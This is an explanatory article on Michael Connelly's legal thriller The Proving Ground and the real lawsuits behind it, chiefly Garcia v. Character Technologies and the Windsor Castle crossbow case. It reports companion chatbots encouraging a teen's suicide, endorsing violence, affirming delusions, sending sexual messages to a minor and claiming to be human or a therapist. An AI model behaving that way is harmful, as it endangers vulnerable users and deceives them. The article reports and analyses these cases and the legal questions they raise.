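# Michael Connelly's The Proving Ground and the real lawsuits over chatbot harm

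## What is the novel about, and which real cases did Connelly say he used?

*The Proving Ground*, a legal thriller by the American crime novelist Michael Connelly, came out on 21 October 2025. In the novel, a teenage boy has killed his former girlfriend, and her mother sues the company behind a chatbot that she says encouraged him. There are real lawsuits of this general kind. In 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families have since brought similar cases. Connelly wrote his novel while the Florida case was still in its early stages, and American courts have only begun to work out how far developers are responsible for what their chatbots write to users.

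Connelly reported on crime for newspapers for more than a decade before he became a full-time novelist, according to The Strand Magazine's *Interview with Michael Connelly*. His best-known characters are the Los Angeles detective Harry Bosch and Mickey Haller, the "Lincoln Lawyer", a defence attorney who works out of his car. *The Proving Ground* is the eighth Haller novel. Connelly told L. Wayne Hicks, in an interview for CrimeReads, that one more book about a client accused of a crime "was going to get old for me". So he moved Haller into the civil courts, as what Connelly calls a public interest lawyer.

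The case is *Randolph v. Tidalwaiv Technologies*. Haller's client, Brenda Randolph, has lost her only child, 16-year-old Rebecca. Rebecca had broken up with Aaron Colton, a 16-year-old at her school who had grown attached to Clair, Tidalwaiv's companion chatbot for teenagers. According to the publisher's synopsis, Clair told him he could kill Rebecca for her disloyalty. Randolph sues for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that results in harm to someone. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Proving Ground* (2025), a review published two months before the book, Tidalwaiv allegedly released Clair without training it for a young and vulnerable audience and disregarded ethical concerns from inside the company. A merger is pending, so the founder would much rather settle than face a verdict.

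Clair is an AI companion, a chatbot built to act as the same friend, partner or fictional character over many conversations. People use ordinary assistant chatbots mostly to get something done, but they return to a companion for its company. Replika, a real app, lets users create a companion, talk with it and see it as a figure on the screen. Its advertising includes the line "Always on your side," according to an Associated Press report in Medicine Hat News.

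That line also suggests how the trouble might start, since a program designed to be supportive may remain so when a user announces a plan to hurt someone, unless its makers have done something to prevent it. Measures meant to stop a chatbot from producing harmful replies are usually called guardrails. They include training that can make a model more likely to refuse certain requests, filters that can block a message before the user sees it, and rules that can keep children off the service. Haller's case depends on which guardrails Tidalwaiv put in place or failed to.

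### The Florida filing

In most of the many interviews he gave around publication, Connelly described the same two real cases. He relied more on Garcia's, which the Irish Times' *Michael Connelly*, an October 2025 interview, gives as his initial inspiration. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by an American free-speech organisation, describes a federal suit in which Garcia alleges that her son's conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character caused his mental health problems and his death.

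The court document interested Connelly as much as the story did. In Matt Nixson's *It's criminal what AI is doing to our young people* (2025), an interview for the Scottish Sunday Express, he says the suit "made a splash" when it was filed and that he then got a copy, which he put at 150 pages. He told the Strand that, by his estimate, about 60 pages were conversation between the boy and the chatbot. In *Michael Connelly Takes on AI* (2025), Mercedes Maguire's interview for The Sydney Morning Herald, he said "probably more than 50 pages". The figures are clearly from memory, but the two counts roughly agree. He told Maguire that he knew he had an interesting story when he read those pages.

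Connelly told Hicks that the filing also gave him "the blueprint" for a trial. The lawyers in Florida were making unusual motions (requests for a ruling from the judge), and he could see how to build drama out of them. He therefore wrote the book as a trial story with Haller rather than a police investigation with Harry Bosch. He says it struck him almost at once that a trial would best suit a story about a chatbot and a teenager.

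The transcripts probably mattered more to Connelly than they would have to another novelist writing about how a chatbot talks. He told the Strand that he had never knowingly used ChatGPT, partly because he is one of the authors suing its maker, OpenAI, for training on their books without permission.

When Connelly summarises the Florida case, he tends to state the mother's allegations as fact. He told the Strand that the chatbot encouraged the boy to kill himself so that the two could be together in eternity. His summary condenses her side's claims and is better read as a record of what struck him than as an account of proven facts.

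Book Blogs' *The Proving Ground by Michael Connelly* (2025), a reader's review, reports that the novel's closing notes cite *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and that the story also draws on Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and *The Singularity Is Nearer* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The people Connelly told Hicks he had consulted are lawyers. He dedicated the novel to two of them, a former newspaper colleague who became a criminal defence attorney and that man's law partner. The dedication thanks them for answering his questions for twenty years, though he told Hicks it was really twenty-five. The former colleague used to practise in the federal courts of the Middle District of Florida, which includes Orlando, where Connelly sets the boy's death. However, Connelly did not tell Hicks that he had discussed the Garcia suit with either man.

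By the time the novel was in the shops, others had filed suits like Garcia's. Connelly told The Irish Times that there were now many very similar cases in the United States, "a couple involving suicides, a couple of violence against other people", and that it seemed to be "becoming a groundswell". He was describing the situation in late 2025, not listing his sources. Publishers Weekly had reviewed the finished book by 4 August, so suits filed after that came too late to influence it.

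### The intruder at Windsor Castle

The boy in the Florida case died himself, but the boy in the novel kills somebody else, and Connelly had an English precedent for that. He told Maguire that he had been "gathering string" on the subject for a while, a newspaper expression for collecting material before there is a story to use it in. That material included the case of a young man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Connelly told Hicks that he already had it when he read about the Florida case. This fits with The Irish Times calling Garcia the initial inspiration, if the Florida suit was what led him to turn the material into a book.

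Connelly retells the Windsor case loosely. He told the Strand that the intruder climbed the wall with a crossbow and that security "tackled" him "right away". He told Maguire that the intruder carried a bow and arrow and had a long relationship with the chatbot that encouraged him. He told Hicks that the intruder was trying to kill the Queen "at the urging of a chatbot". *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (Melley, 2023), an Associated Press report, also led with the chatbot "girlfriend". *Rex -and- Jaswant Singh Chail* (2023), Mr Justice Hilliard's sentencing remarks, gives a detailed and much more complicated account.

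On the morning of Christmas Day 2021, a police protection officer saw Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, walking through a private part of the castle grounds in a metal mask, holding a loaded crossbow. He had climbed in with a rope ladder and, according to the BBC (2023), had been inside for about two hours. In Hilliard's account, the officer drew a taser and shouted at Chail to drop the weapon and kneel. Chail did so without being tackled, repeating that he was there to kill the Queen.

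Chail joined Replika on 2 December 2021, only 23 days before his arrest, and created a companion named Sarai. His plan was already well advanced. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived it early in 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, when British troops fired on a crowd of Indians and killed hundreds. That spring he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and parts of the armed forces, in some cases to get closer to the royal family. In September he searched online for the Queen's Christmas arrangements, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow.

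So the chatbot can't have given Chail the idea. It's harder to say whether it helped to keep him going, because some of its replies encouraged him and others discouraged him. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it replied that he didn't seem so. When he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, it assured him that this would be all right. But on 11 December, after he wrote that he would probably die, it answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. In a single exchange on Christmas Eve, it said that it would never let him die but agreed that they would be united in death.

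Chail later told the police that he had come out of hiding and given himself up because he remembered the reply about living, which came from the same program that had comforted him. Hilliard accepted this account and wrote that Chail recalled those words "and so he abandoned his plan", though Chail may have improved the story in his own defence.

Three psychiatrists gave evidence and disagreed about much, including whether Chail had been psychotic. Two of them had fairly similar views on the chatbot's role. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail, thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to give. Professor Blackwood, for the prosecution, believed that Chail always knew he was dealing with software, but that its supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Chail told Brown that the "angels" he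 experienced, including Sarai, encouraged him but never told him to kill the Queen.

Hilliard treated the chatbot mainly as part of Chail's illness. He found that Chail had lost touch with reality by 25 December and was deluded in believing that he was speaking to an angel through the app. He also found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before the psychosis, which began in September at the earliest, and that his responsibility was therefore still significant. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five on licence, meaning supervised release. Chail was to stay in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, until he was well enough for prison. He was the only defendant and the charges were criminal, so the court did not have to decide whether the makers of Replika were at fault.

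Connelly has not explained how he combined the two cases, but it is easy to see. The Florida case gave him a grieving mother, a company to sue and the documents from a real lawsuit. He could take from the Windsor case a young man who plans to kill someone and whose chatbot companion responds approvingly. He then made the chatbot's role much clearer than it was at Windsor. Haller would have a far weaker case if Colton had bought his weapon weeks before he met Clair and if Clair had also urged him to live.

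### Jack McEvoy and the questions for the reader

The book's second investigator is Jack McEvoy, a journalist from another of Connelly's series, who asks to watch the case from the inside so that he can write about it. Haller has him read the many documents from discovery, the stage of a suit in which each side must hand over relevant material to the other. "I've always used Jack to explore new technology," Connelly told The Irish Times, listing the earlier subjects as the internet, then data storage, then the collection and analysis of DNA. He admitted that fitting McEvoy into a Haller book was difficult.

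McEvoy is also the character most like Connelly. In an interview with AARP (2020), five years before this novel, Connelly said that McEvoy says and does what he himself would. He also described a habit, found in many of his books, of looking at an advance in technology and asking who is "looking to turn it against us". It seems fair, then, to take McEvoy's worries about AI as close to Connelly's own. The job Haller gives McEvoy, searching a great pile of legal papers for the story, resembles what Connelly did with the Florida filing.

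Connelly's worries about AI are narrower than the plot might suggest. He told Nixson that he isn't the "anti-AI guy", and he praised the advances in medicine and communications to the Strand. He told The Irish Times that AI "will change the world for the better", but that it frightens him how little foresight, government control or common sense has gone with it. In The Guardian's *'Every Kind of Creative Discipline Is in Danger'* (2025), he said he had feared that the technology was moving so fast that the novel would seem "archaic" before it was published. But the run of new lawsuits made the premise look less far-fetched in October 2025 than it would have a year earlier.

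Connelly says he does not want to tell readers what to think. He told Maguire he wanted to "plant questions", above all whether this is the society the reader wants. Newstalk ZB's *Michael Connelly 'raises a flag' on AI in newest Mickey Haller novel* (2025), based on a New Zealand radio interview, gives the question as "are we moving too fast?" In The Irish Times, he asked whether there should be more or better guardrails. He seems to use "guardrails" more broadly than an engineer would, to include laws and regulators as well as filters inside the software.

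Connelly exaggerates the lack of law. He told Nixson that AI is "kind of like the Wild West", with almost no government control and "no laws or anything", and Haller uses the same comparison in the novel. Few laws had been written specifically for chatbots when Connelly was working on the book, but Brenda Randolph sues for negligence, a general rule much older than computers.

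## What happened in Garcia v. Character Technologies?

Megan Garcia filed her suit in the federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024, nearly eight months after her son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life at 14. She is a lawyer, but two American groups that sue technology companies, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, represented her. Their *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) is 93 pages long. Connelly remembered 150, so he may have read a later version or counted exhibits.

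The suit concerns Character.AI, an app from the Californian company Character Technologies, on which users chat with AI "characters". Some imitate celebrities or fictional people, and users can also create their own. The company advertised the characters as "AIs that feel alive". Until the summer of 2024, the app was rated for children 12 and over.

Garcia amended the complaint that November, and Judge Anne Conway summarised the new version in the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. According to Garcia, Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and was addicted to it within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen, and some of the conversations were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without her and felt he had fallen in love. He left a school basketball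 team and spent more time alone in his room. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but blamed social media because they did not know about the app.

On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found the phone and wrote to the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The character asked him to do so as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it answered "please do my sweet king". He died shortly afterwards.

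None of these last messages mentions death, and a person might write "come home" to any absent lover. Garcia's case therefore depends heavily on earlier conversations in which, she alleges, Sewell told the character about suicidal thoughts. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes one in which the character asked whether he was considering suicide, and he mentioned a worry about it. The character told him not to talk that way, but added that his worry was no good reason to hold back.

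### The defendants and the claims

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet. Her lawyers had to justify suing Google, which had not released the app. They pointed out that both founders had been Google engineers working on LaMDA, an early large language model (the kind of program behind a modern chatbot). The founders wanted to release LaMDA to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in November 2021 to start their own company, which Garcia alleges they and Google understood as a way around Google's rules.

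The connection with Google continued after the founders left. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with the computing power to run its model. In August 2024 it paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the technology and brought both founders back as employees. Garcia's lawyers argued that Google had contributed so much money, staff and technology that a court could treat it as a co-creator of the app. A Google spokesman, Jose Castaneda, told the ABA Journal that the two companies were separate and unrelated, and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing the model. The $2.7 billion deal casts doubt on the word "unrelated", but the denial about design mattered more to the case.

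Garcia claimed wrongful death and negligence. She also claimed strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless. She alleged both a design defect, meaning a danger built into the app, and a failure to warn parents and children about it. She complained under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices about characters that insisted they were real people and others that posed as licensed therapists. She made several other claims, including one over the subscription fees and personal data the company had collected from her son. She sought money and a court order to stop the company from using his data to train its models.

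### The defence

Character Technologies asked Conway in January 2025 to dismiss the suit. Its main argument was that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. In the motion, which the Washington think tank AEI quotes, the company's lawyers noted that courts have regularly dismissed suits over harmful speech, including speech that "allegedly caused a minor to commit suicide or homicide". According to the ABA Journal, they compared the case with one from the 1980s in which parents blamed their son's death on an Ozzy Osbourne song.

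The company based this argument on its users' right to receive what the characters write, not on its own right to speak. If Garcia's suit succeeded, it would restrict the users' right.

Character Technologies also argued that it owed Sewell no legal duty because it had no special relationship with him. It said product liability did not apply because the app was a service. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. The founders, who live in California, argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

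### Judge Conway's ruling

Conway ruled in May 2025, after an April hearing. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then give her a remedy. The ruling therefore determined which claims Garcia could try to prove, not whether the app had harmed Sewell or whether anyone was liable for his death.

Strict liability in Florida applies only to a "product". The legal text adopted there doesn't define the word, but gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. American courts have generally refused to extend it to words and ideas, for instance when bereaved families blamed a killing on a video game. But in 2022 a Florida judge let a person hit by a Lyft driver sue the ride-hailing company over its app. The person claimed that the app had distracted the driver, which had nothing to do with any idea it expressed.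 Conway took the same approach, treating Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of design were the lack of age checks and of any way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms.

This line is easier to draw for Lyft than for a chatbot. An age check is clearly a matter of design, but the human mannerisms include stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm", which reach the user as text, like everything else a character writes. Conway did not explain how a jury should separate the design from the words, and she did not have to at this stage.

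The company did better on the question of duty of care than the result suggests. Florida law does not normally hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had taken charge of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of Sewell, and Conway noted that her lawyers had cited no authority for treating control of the app as a substitute. But under a broader Florida rule, people whose activities create a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control that risk. Garcia's allegation that the defendants knew of the dangers was enough for her negligence claim to proceed.

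The failure-to-warn claim also survived. The defence had objected that Garcia never showed she habitually read software warnings. Conway knew of no rule requiring her to show this, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger.

Google stayed in the case on two grounds. First, a component supplier can be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product and thereby made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the app's model had been developed on Google's architecture and could not have run without Google's chips. Second, she accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. Conway found it plausible that Google knew, because its own employees had studied the risks of LaMDA. Conway also distinguished Google's computing services from the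 services in a 2023 Supreme Court case about Twitter and the terrorist group ISIS. Twitter had offered ISIS only what it offered everyone, whereas Google had allegedly fitted its services to one customer's needs.

Conway postponed a final decision on whether the court had power over the founders. Garcia's lawyers accepted that it had none under the usual rules, but argued that the company was merely the founders' alter ego, with no independent existence. Conway gave Garcia time to look for evidence of this and let the founders raise their objection again after 90 days. Alphabet left the case because Garcia had asked to drop it as a defendant.

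Conway completely dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact before they find conduct outrageous enough, and Sewell had interacted with the characters only through a screen. In any case, Conway wrote, the conduct was directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present for it.

### Was it speech?

Conway considered the First Amendment defence in two steps. The first was whether Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, and she decided that it could. People ordinarily can't go to court over somebody else's rights, but there are exceptions. In 1976 the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men the law stopped from buying beer, and Conway thought Character Technologies was in much the same position.

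Character Technologies still had to persuade Judge Conway that its characters' output was speech. Its lawyers compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media. Conway objected that they never explained how a chatbot resembles these things. The Supreme Court had held that video games are protected because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue, and she wanted similar reasoning about chatbots.

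Conway found some help in an opinion that Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett thought that an algorithm written to remove certain opinions from a website carries out a human choice about what to say. She was less sure that a human being has chosen to express anything when a website's owners tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave it to determine what that means. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this second case, so she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

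People on both sides have treated this decision as firmer than it was. Courthouse News reported that Conway had said language models are not speech. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family, says in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* that she concluded chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. But she left both questions open. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, rightly points to the words "at this stage" in her heading.

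Connelly's version is less accurate. He told The Guardian, in paraphrase, that the judge would not grant a machine human rights. In a footnote to the order, Conway does write that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights, but nobody had asked her to find otherwise. The free-speech organisation FIRE (2025) pointed out in a brief to the court that no party in this case, or in any other it knew of, had claimed First Amendment rights for an AI system. The rights in dispute belonged to the people using the app. Similarly, the fact that a printing press has no rights doesn't allow a government to ban what it prints.

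FIRE mainly objected that Conway had overlooked the people behind a chatbot's output. Developers choose the training material and adjust the model until it writes the way they want, and users steer it with every message, so in FIRE's view the output expresses something of both. FIRE argued that the First Amendment clearly covers interactive fan fiction about *Game of Thrones*, or a conversation with an actor dressed as one of the characters. It added that several people have sued AI companies for defamation, which would make no sense if a chatbot's false statements weren't speech. It also warned that a government free to regulate AI output could forbid chatbots to criticise officials.

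Several of these points are good, especially the comparison with fan fiction. The warning about government power is weaker because it assumes Conway ruled that the First Amendment doesn't protect any AI output.

Garcia's lawyers had answered that speech requires someone who means to express something, and that no human meant anything by the messages Sewell received. They took this requirement from a test that courts use for conduct, such as burning a flag, and Conway agreed with the defence that the test was not designed for words. FIRE also noted that Garcia's own complaint describes the messages as "what they said to Sewell", meaning what the defendants said through their product, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that nobody was speaking.

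The company had the opposite problem. If the messages were speech, someone was presumably speaking, but the company invoked only the rights of the audience. Goldman wonders what role that leaves for the company in the First Amendment argument. The company never had to explain this to a jury, but it may understandably not have wanted to claim the characters' messages to a 14-year-old as its own.

FIRE's brief supported a request for an immediate appeal, before any trial, as did the Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The industry groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) backed a similar request from Google. Conway denied both requests in July. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would go forward even if the appeals court disagreed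 with her, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations to reach a decision.

### From the Senate to a settlement

Garcia's lawyers filed a second amended complaint on 1 July 2025. The founders again objected to the court's jurisdiction over them, and Garcia opposed the objection in a filing on 8 September. On 16 September, she appeared before a Senate subcommittee examining harm from chatbots.

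In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), Garcia said she had learned through the lawsuit that Sewell wrote more to the chatbot in his last minutes than she had known. Her lawyers had seen these messages and referred to them in the September filing. She said she could not see them because Character Technologies had claimed them as confidential "trade secrets".

She also answered the free-speech defence differently from her lawyers. She told the senators that an adult who sent a child the sexual messages her son received would be in prison. This argument doesn't depend on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, because American law already punishes some speech to children. She asked Congress to rule out the First Amendment as a defence for child exploitation through AI products, and to preserve the state product liability laws her own case relied on. Her other requests included age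 checks, safety testing and a right for parents to see their children's data.

By then, Character Technologies had given under-18s a separate model with less sensitive or suggestive content and had begun notifying them when they had spent more than an hour on the platform. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for everyone under 18, and the change took effect in November. It also introduced age checks, the lack of which Garcia had called a defect. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits*, reports that the company said it was setting "a precedent that prioritizes teen safety", and notes that the changes might protect it from further suits. Lawyers for the families worried about how the company would enforce the ban and how a sudden break would affect children who had grown dependent on the characters.

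A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, both founders and Google before the case reached trial. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. In one of the cases, a family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

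The January agreement was "in principle", and the companies and families did not disclose its terms. Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. Conway's court dismissed Garcia's suit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). About a week after the news, Character Technologies and the Social Media Victims Law Center issued a friendly joint statement about working together on young people's safety.

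The parties seem to have completed the deal. In July 2026 a company spokesperson told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the company had reached "a comprehensive settlement of all claims" in the families' suits over alleged injuries to minors (*'Social media on steroids'*, 2026). No jury heard Garcia's evidence, and no higher court reviewed what Conway wrote about speech.

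## How closely does the fictional case follow the real ones?

What follows gives away the ending of *The Proving Ground*.

Connelly had a copy of Megan Garcia's complaint, and he seems to have used part of its first page in Haller's opening statement with few changes. Garcia's lawyers begin the complaint by alleging that AI developers intentionally give their systems "anthropomorphic [human-like] qualities to obfuscate between fiction and reality". Haller tells his jury about "anthropomorphic qualities to blur the line between fantasy and reality", as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to *The Proving Ground*.

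A few lines later, Garcia's lawyers quote a 2023 letter in which 54 attorneys general described "a race against time to protect the children of our country" from AI. The passage ends, "Now is the time to act." Haller finishes his opening statement by reading the same warning, which is also the novel's epigraph.

The lawyers also use "Garbage In, Garbage Out" as a heading and explain it as the principle that flawed input to a computer produces flawed output. Two of Haller's witnesses explain it to the jury. The lawyers mention ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that many people took for a human psychotherapist, and one of the same witnesses discusses it too. The lawyers also mention an AI ethics researcher who alleged that Google fired her in connection with a paper on the risks of large language models. In the novel, Haller's most important inside witness is an ethicist whom Tidalwaiv fired after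 she warned about its chatbot.

It is an inference that Connelly borrowed all this from the complaint, and some of the evidence is weak. "Garbage in, garbage out" is an old programmers' saying, and ELIZA appears in most popular histories of chatbots, so Connelly could have found either elsewhere. The attorneys general published their letter, and Garcia's lawyers used it again, along with the "garbage" heading, in a Texas suit, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024). But Garcia's complaint opens with the sentence about anthropomorphic qualities, while the Texas one opens with the letter, and Haller's version of that sentence is too close to be a coincidence. Connelly wasn't hiding his source, since the novel's closing notes cite Garcia's case.

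Connelly may have confused the fictional chatbot with the real one when he described the Florida case to The Strand Magazine. In the novel, a detective outside Aaron's bedroom hears Aaron's chatbot describe Romeo and Juliet as together in eternity, a phrase he recognises from a Blue Öyster Cult song. Connelly used much the same words about the Florida case, but the last messages Garcia's lawyers quote are about coming home.

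### The two cases side by side

| | *The Proving Ground* | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A 16-year-old boy kills his former girlfriend | A 14-year-old boy takes his own life |
| Who sues | The victim's mother, later joined by the killer's parents | The user's mother |
| Chatbot | Clair, which the boy customises as "Wren"; rated 13+ | Character.AI, mainly a *Game of Thrones* character; rated 12+ at the time |
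| Chat logs | A hard drive that someone leaves in Haller's car | Screenshots and a transcript in the complaint; the company keeps the last messages confidential |
| Evidence that the company knew | Memos and testimony from a dismissed ethicist | Press reports and Google's own research |
| Ending | Settlement during the trial for $52 million, with a public apology | Settlement before trial, on undisclosed terms |

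The change of plaintiff matters because Brenda Randolph is suing over a product that somebody else was using. Her daughter put up with it for a while, then told her mother, "I broke up with them", meaning Aaron and Wren. Garcia's closest counterparts in the novel are Aaron's parents, Bruce and Trisha Colton, who hire Haller to bring their own negligence suit. Connelly gives them a less flattering part. They settle for $3 million when the trial starts to go badly, and Randolph carries on alone.

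Connelly also kept the suicide, but in the novel the police break down the door in time to stop it. The detective interprets the last conversation between Wren and Aaron as an attempt to persuade the boy to die.

The novel makes Wren's part in the killing very clear. The chatbot tells Aaron that it is all right to hurt Becca because she hurt him. It also gives him nine possible combinations for his father's gun safe, one of which works. Garcia alleged that a chatbot had encouraged her son, but not that it gave him this kind of practical help.

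The fight over company documents is closer to the real cases. In the published extract from *The Proving Ground*, Tidalwaiv has handed over twelve terabytes of discovery but blacked out everything important. Its lawyers call the missing material the "keys to the kingdom", and Haller replies that the company can't claim it had guardrails and then refuse to reveal them. Garcia faced the same kind of objection when Character Technologies claimed her son's last messages were trade secrets.

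Haller gets around this obstacle in ways typical of a thriller. Judge Ruhlin lets the redactions stand, but Jack McEvoy notices that the company has removed one recipient's name from all its internal emails, which leads him to the ethicist, Naomi Kitchens. Haller obtains Aaron's chat logs by leaving a hard drive on the desk of the district attorney, his former wife. Soon afterwards he finds an identical drive in his unlocked car, containing everything from the boy's laptop.

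Kitchens gives the jury direct evidence that the company ignored a warning, something Garcia's lawyers could only argue at that stage. Kitchens had objected in writing to the 13+ rating and to the all-male coding team. In an email on the day she lost her job, she warned that Tidalwaiv could be liable if Clair encouraged a child to do wrong. The nearest thing in Garcia's complaint is a published research paper on LaMDA, in which Shazeer, De Freitas and their co-authors acknowledge that people extend social expectations to human-like systems even when they know these aren't human. The paper is useful to a plaintiff, but that remark is about people and machines in general, while Kitchens was writing about a particular app for teenagers.

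Tidalwaiv's settlement offers change with the evidence. Randolph turns down $20 million because the company won't apologise, and then $50 million on the weekend before the trial. After the defence embarrasses Kitchens over an undisclosed relationship with a colleague, the offer drops to $5 million and then rises to $10 million. Later Haller produces his evidence against one of the company's programmers, along with a draft motion to call Wren itself as a witness, and Tidalwaiv agrees to pay $52 million. Its representative also reads out the apology Randolph has been holding out for: "We failed here and deeply apologize."

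Connelly finished the book months before Garcia settled, and he correctly guessed that a company in this position would avoid a verdict. The apology is less realistic, since Garcia's settlement included no public admission of liability. Connelly also has several jurors tell Haller afterwards that they were ready to find for Randolph, which is reassurance Garcia never got.

### Could one coder have done it?

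The trial centres on how Wren spelled one word when it urged Aaron to be its "hERo". Michael Spindler, a Caltech professor who is Haller's AI expert, testifies that the capital E and R honour Elliot Rodger, a real mass murderer. Some "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and blame women for it, treat Rodger as a hero. Spindler is sure that the spelling "was in the code and not something the chatbot styled on its own", as quoted in the study guide to *The Proving Ground*. Haller blames Nathan Whittaker, a programmer who worked on Clair for seven years and whose username Haller has linked to misogynistic websites. He calls this his rotten-apple theory. Tidalwaiv settles before he has to finish proving it.

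The theory is doubtful as an account of how a chatbot produces text. Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next, rather than programming its sentences one by one. Garcia's lawyers put the largest publicly documented training set, as of 2024, at about 18 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. (They convert this to 22.5 trillion words, but a token is usually shorter than an English word, so they apparently did the conversion backwards.) One programmer's opinions would be a negligible part of that much text.

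Two later steps give individuals more influence. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of data, such as sample conversations or people's ratings of its replies. Persona instructions then describe the character the model is to play. On Character.AI, a user creating a character could supply a name, a greeting, a short description and a longer "definition", which often contained sample dialogue. The system passes this text to the model along with the conversation, so the user's messages also affect the replies.

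Instructions like these influence the model's responses, but the model can still violate them. Garcia's lawyers had a tester, registered as a 13-year-old, create a character with the explicit instruction that she would never kiss anyone. After only a few exchanges, the character "kissed" the tester.

So a hostile employee could plant "hERo" in a chatbot by slipping it into the fine-tuning examples or the persona instructions. He would probably have to do it deliberately, and somebody could look for his additions in the company's data or instructions. But Spindler found the spelling in online glossaries of incel language, which suggests a more ordinary explanation. A model trained on a large part of the internet could have learned it from pages like those, without Whittaker's help.

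Kitchens offers the better theory when she testifies that Tidalwaiv trained an app for teenagers on material meant for adults, which is close to what the real plaintiffs allege. The lawyers in the Texas case point out that hostile remarks about a boy's parents came from several different characters and resembled the outrage common on internet forums. If the hostility did come from such forums, no single employee had to put it there. The Texas plaintiffs do claim that Character Technologies' two founders personally coded much of the model, but they blame the founders for releasing it despite the danger, not for passing on their own hatreds.

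The changes that Garcia's lawyers wanted are mostly undramatic. They wanted the app's characters to stop calling themselves "I" and telling stories about lives they have never had. They wanted the app to drop its realistic voices and the three dots that make a program look like a person typing. They also wanted clearer warnings, and sexual material restricted to adults. A company could make all of these mistakes without employing anybody like Whittaker, and they are harder to dramatize in a novel than a hateful programmer on the witness stand.

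### Real suits over violence against others

When Connelly was writing, the real suit closest to his plot was probably the one two families filed in Texas in December 2024. One of the children was J.F., a 17-year-old whose parents had limited his screen time. According to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, an NPR report, a Character.AI chatbot allegedly wrote to him that it was sometimes "not surprised" to read of a child killing abusive parents, and added, "I just have no hope for your parents."

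The message is ugly, but J.F.'s lawyers overstate it when they say it calls murder a reasonable response. They also allege that he had punched and bitten family members, though nobody died. In the novel, Aaron wishes his parents were gone and Wren replies that they can make that happen, so Connelly may have had the Texas case in mind.

Character Technologies would not discuss the suit but said it had guardrails for teenagers. Google stressed that it and Character Technologies were different companies. Both settled with the family when they settled with Garcia.

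The suits that followed the novel's publication mostly concern ChatGPT, a general assistant. Plaintiffs in several of them allege that it strengthened a user's false beliefs about someone close to the user. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). *ChatGPT encouraged matricide, claims San Francisco suit against OpenAI, Microsoft* (So, 2025) lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the defendants and describes the case as reportedly the first to link AI to a homicide.

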